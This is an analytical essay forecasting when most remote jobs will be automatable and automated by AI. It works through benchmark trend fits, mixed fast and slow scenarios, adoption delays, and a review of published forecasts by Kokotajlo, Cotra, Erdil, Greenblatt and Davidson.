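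However, that result depends on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the record would have been 21.3%, the July curve would have looked much too fast, and a new fit would have reached 90% in about May 2028. A forecaster who refits the curve after every release should expect the forecast date to jump by months each time.

Welingelichte Kringen also reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that the score doubles every three months. This matches the record so far, since 2.5% doubled four times is 40%. One more doubling would give about 83% in February 2027, and the next would give an impossible 165%. The logistic curve gives 62% for February and works better once a share is well above 10%.

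OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks provide a separate check. Logistic curves through the rates for March and October 2026 reach 90% in early 2028, about half a year after the Index does, for both two-to-four-hour tasks and longer ones. But the Index and OpenAI's figures both cover work that somebody has already defined. Hong found that Fable 5.2, which passed 41% of the Index, did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so 90% on the Index could come years before 90% of remote jobs can be automated.

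### Adding adoption and mixing two scenarios

The full forecast combines two scenarios. In the fast one, the slowest necessary skills improve about as quickly as software skills have. In the other, they improve at the pace of Tesla's driving software.

| Input | Fast | Driving-like | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% of remote jobs are automatable | 2 | 5 | Assumed |
| R | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumed |
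| Doubling time | 4 months | 20 months | METR's estimates |
| Years from 10% to 90% automatable | 3.3 | 16.6 | Calculated |
| Further years until 90% are automated | 8 | 8 | Assumed |
| Total from the start of 2027 | About 13 | About 30 | Calculated |

The eight-year adoption delay starts when 90% of jobs are automatable, but employers would begin to switch earlier. In the fast scenario, 11 years pass between 10% of jobs being automatable and 90% being automated. Lifts and telephone switchboards each took about 30 years to go from 10% to 90% automated, so the assumption already allows for software being easier to install.

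Freelance work should show the shortest delays, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. The fall is small, but the data end in March 2026, when the best agent passed about 4% of the Index, so clients had little reason to replace most freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Neither study shows how clients respond to a system that can do 41% of projects like those in the Index.

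Each scenario also needs a spread. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true wait is between half and twice the scenario's median, following a lognormal distribution (assumed). If w is the weight on the driving-like scenario, the chance that the transition is complete within t years is:

P(t) = (1 − w) × P_fast(t) + w × P_driving(t)

| Weight on driving-like pace | Median year, 90% automatable | Median year, 90% automated | Chance automated by end of 2035 | Chance not automated by end of 2060 |
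|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2040 | 22% | 7% |
| 20% | 2033 | 2041 | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 2034 | 2043 | 18% | 15% |
| 40% | 2035 | 2044 | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | 2037 | 2046 | 13% | 22% |

Raising the weight from 10% to 50% delays the median date of automation by six years. It has a larger effect on the extremes, tripling the chance that automation is unfinished in 2060. Adding five years to the adoption delay would move the median by about as much as this change in weight, although forecasters argue far less about the delay.

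A weight of 20% to 30% seems reasonable. METR found doubling times of two to six months for most of the computer skills it could measure, which is a reason against a high weight. But the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks barely grew, and nobody has measured a doubling time for skills such as knowing which client's explanation to believe.

### The 2023 dialogue and its revisions

In November 2023, three forecasters who knew the evidence well debated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40.

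Kokotajlo thought developers would soon train language models into agents that could work continuously, and that a few years of engineering would add what they lacked, such as long-term memory. Erdil expected models to lack important abilities, including learning new skills from few examples and coping with unfamiliar situations. One critic of Kokotajlo's date proposed a test case, a software project that takes a skilled person a week. He doubted that AI could complete one within four years, because existing models lacked long-term memory and couldn't explore a problem by trial and error. Within three years, the best models reached a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's clean tasks. They are still far from being able to do 99% of remote jobs, the milestone for which Kokotajlo's original median date was late 2027.

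By about the start of 2025, Cotra had shortened her forecast to roughly halfway between her original figure and Kokotajlo's, which is about seven years if "halfway" means the geometric mean. AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on programming tasks of a few hours. But she had been too optimistic about a reliable assistant for booking flights and restaurants, which she expected to arrive before AI could handle programming tasks of more than an hour. Kokotajlo's median for general AI was still 2027 at that time.

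Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a specific prediction they disagreed about. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't program, has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to build and run most of them, while he designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. Today's coding agents make Kokotajlo's side look much stronger, although OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that involve launching a training run.

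All three were forecasting what AI could do, not when employers would use it. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to automate their own research within about a day of being able to, but the rest of the economy to take longer. One reader thought ordinary businesses would need at least a decade, give or take five years. He pointed out that property lawyers still employed staff for routine document checks that he believed AI could already do.

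### Erdil's case for 20 years

By April 2025, Erdil had halved his median to about 20 years and put the chance of full automation within ten years at 30% (*The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, 2025). He first estimated the world's annual wage bill for remote-capable jobs at about $20 trillion and asked when Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would have revenue that large. If Nvidia kept growing exponentially at its recent rate, it would take seven to eight years. But he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and drew a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

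If seven doublings remain and we assume the first takes a year, all seven take 7 years at a constant rate but 26 with Erdil's slowdown. Because revenue measures what customers pay for, his 20 years is closer to a forecast of when work will be automated than of when it could be. Part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo therefore comes from the definition.

Erdil's second argument is that AI will need an enormous amount of computing power to do all remote work. He chose a natural threshold, the combined computing power of all human brains, or roughly 10²⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so capacity would have to double a little over 11 times to reach it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions of new AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. If the total kept growing that fast,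 it would cross Erdil's threshold in about 2033, well before his median. However, his estimate of computing power per brain could be wrong by a large factor, and spending can't grow at this pace indefinitely.

He also expected agents to cost more as their work became more complex. OpenAI's own use supports this. The company says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, far more than most remote workers earn. The researchers evidently find it worthwhile, since the median survey respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. A firm that wants AI to replace a bookkeeper could not pay anything close to $600,000 a year.

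#### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave full automation within ten years a 65% to 70% chance, about twice Erdil's figure. He objected that Erdil had left out AI systems that are much faster and more capable than people. Greenblatt argued that technology would surely advance much more slowly if everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the cleverest person alive were only as clever as today's average person, so much faster and more capable AI should speed it up, at least in some fields. Companies could pay extra for very fast AI in AI research, where speed is most valuable, long before they automated all remote work.

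A defender of Erdil could answer that research needs experiments as well as thinking, so slower researchers would hurt progress a lot, while faster ones would soon be waiting for computers. Another participant pointed out that this answer requires today's balance between researchers and computers to lie just at the point where extra thinking stops helping. Erdil considered his arguments on this point "not very strong". He gave a 10% chance that progress in AI software would become ten times faster at some point in the following decade without much growth in computing power.

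METR later found that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, which gives Greenblatt some support. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of this speed-up to AI helping with research. Even Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

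A twofold speed-up is far short of tenfold, but Erdil had not expected a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right, he was wrong about that, but his arguments about cost and spending are unaffected.

### Davidson's model and current forecasts

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023 while he was at Open Philanthropy, uses the same idea as the transition-length formula. It estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that firms would need no more than a year to reorganise their work. Davidson's best guess was that training the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training the first, counting better algorithms as well as more chips.

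A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. His median length was about three years, or an average of 2.7 months per doubling, with about a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. The pace is so fast because, in his model, AI helps design chips and algorithms, and investment rises as AI becomes more valuable. The 10,000 is a judgement, much like R, so the model is more useful for showing how its assumptions interact than for giving a date. It also tracks the automation of tasks, and whole jobs would take longer to automate.

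More recent forecasts disagree just as widely as those of 2023.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable | Median 2027 |
| Cotra | 2023 | Same | Median 2036 |
| Erdil | 2023 | Same | Median 2063 |
| Davidson | 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks automatable | Median length 3 years |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045; 30% by 2035 |
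| Greenblatt | 2025 | Same | 65% to 70% by 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | Intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly improving AI | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 contradict each other less than they seem to, because they define the milestone differently. An AI company could automate much of its own research while AI still did worse than the best professionals in many other occupations. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion to bring the remaining abilities soon afterwards, and most of the panel evidently doesn't.

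### Common errors

Averaging the medians of two scenarios gives the wrong median for the combined forecast. With a 70% weight on the scenario with a 13-year median and 30% on the driving-like pace, with a 30-year median, the weighted average is 18 years, or 2045, but the median of the mixture is 16 years, or 2043. The long delays in the slow scenario raise an average much more than a median.

Forecasters also tend to count the same piece of news several times. Fable 5.2 set records on both the Remote Labor Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored 174 on the second index, above the earlier trend. Both results describe the same model, so they are weaker evidence of a faster trend than two good results from different developers would be.

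A fall in employment is easy to attribute to AI without evidence. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000. But Dutch self-employment was falling overall, mainly because of stricter checks on disguised employment, and the statistics office doesn't say whether AI played a part.

### When to revise the forecast

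It helps to decide in advance what would count as a surprise. The curve fitted to the Index scores predicts about 62% in February 2027 and 90% in August. If the log odds grow only half as fast from now on, the August score will be about 71%. A record still near 45% in August would be good evidence of a ceiling, or of a skill that better models don't automatically acquire.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% weight on the driving-like scenario. Assume also that a score of at least 60% in February has a 60% chance if the fast scenario is right and a 20% chance if the driving-like one is. Reaching 60% would lower the weight on the driving-like scenario to 12.5% and move the median date of automation from 2043 to 2041. Missing it would raise the weight to 46% and move the median to about the end of 2045. The changes should be modest because the Index covers self-contained projects, while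 the forecast is about whole jobs.

Results on whole jobs should count for more. If a model met Epoch AI's employee standard in most of Epoch's categories of work, the assumed two years until 10% of jobs are automatable would probably be too long. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real assignments stayed near 15 minutes through 2027, two years would be too short.

The adoption delay needs a separate test, and freelance work will probably provide the first one. Logos, advertisements and sound effects are among the projects AI already does best. If AI can complete most such projects acceptably in 2027, and clients still spend nearly as much on freelancers for them two years later, an eight-year delay is probably too short an estimate for salaried jobs, which are harder to replace. If that spending falls by half within a year, the delay could be much shorter, at least for work that a client can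 describe in a page.
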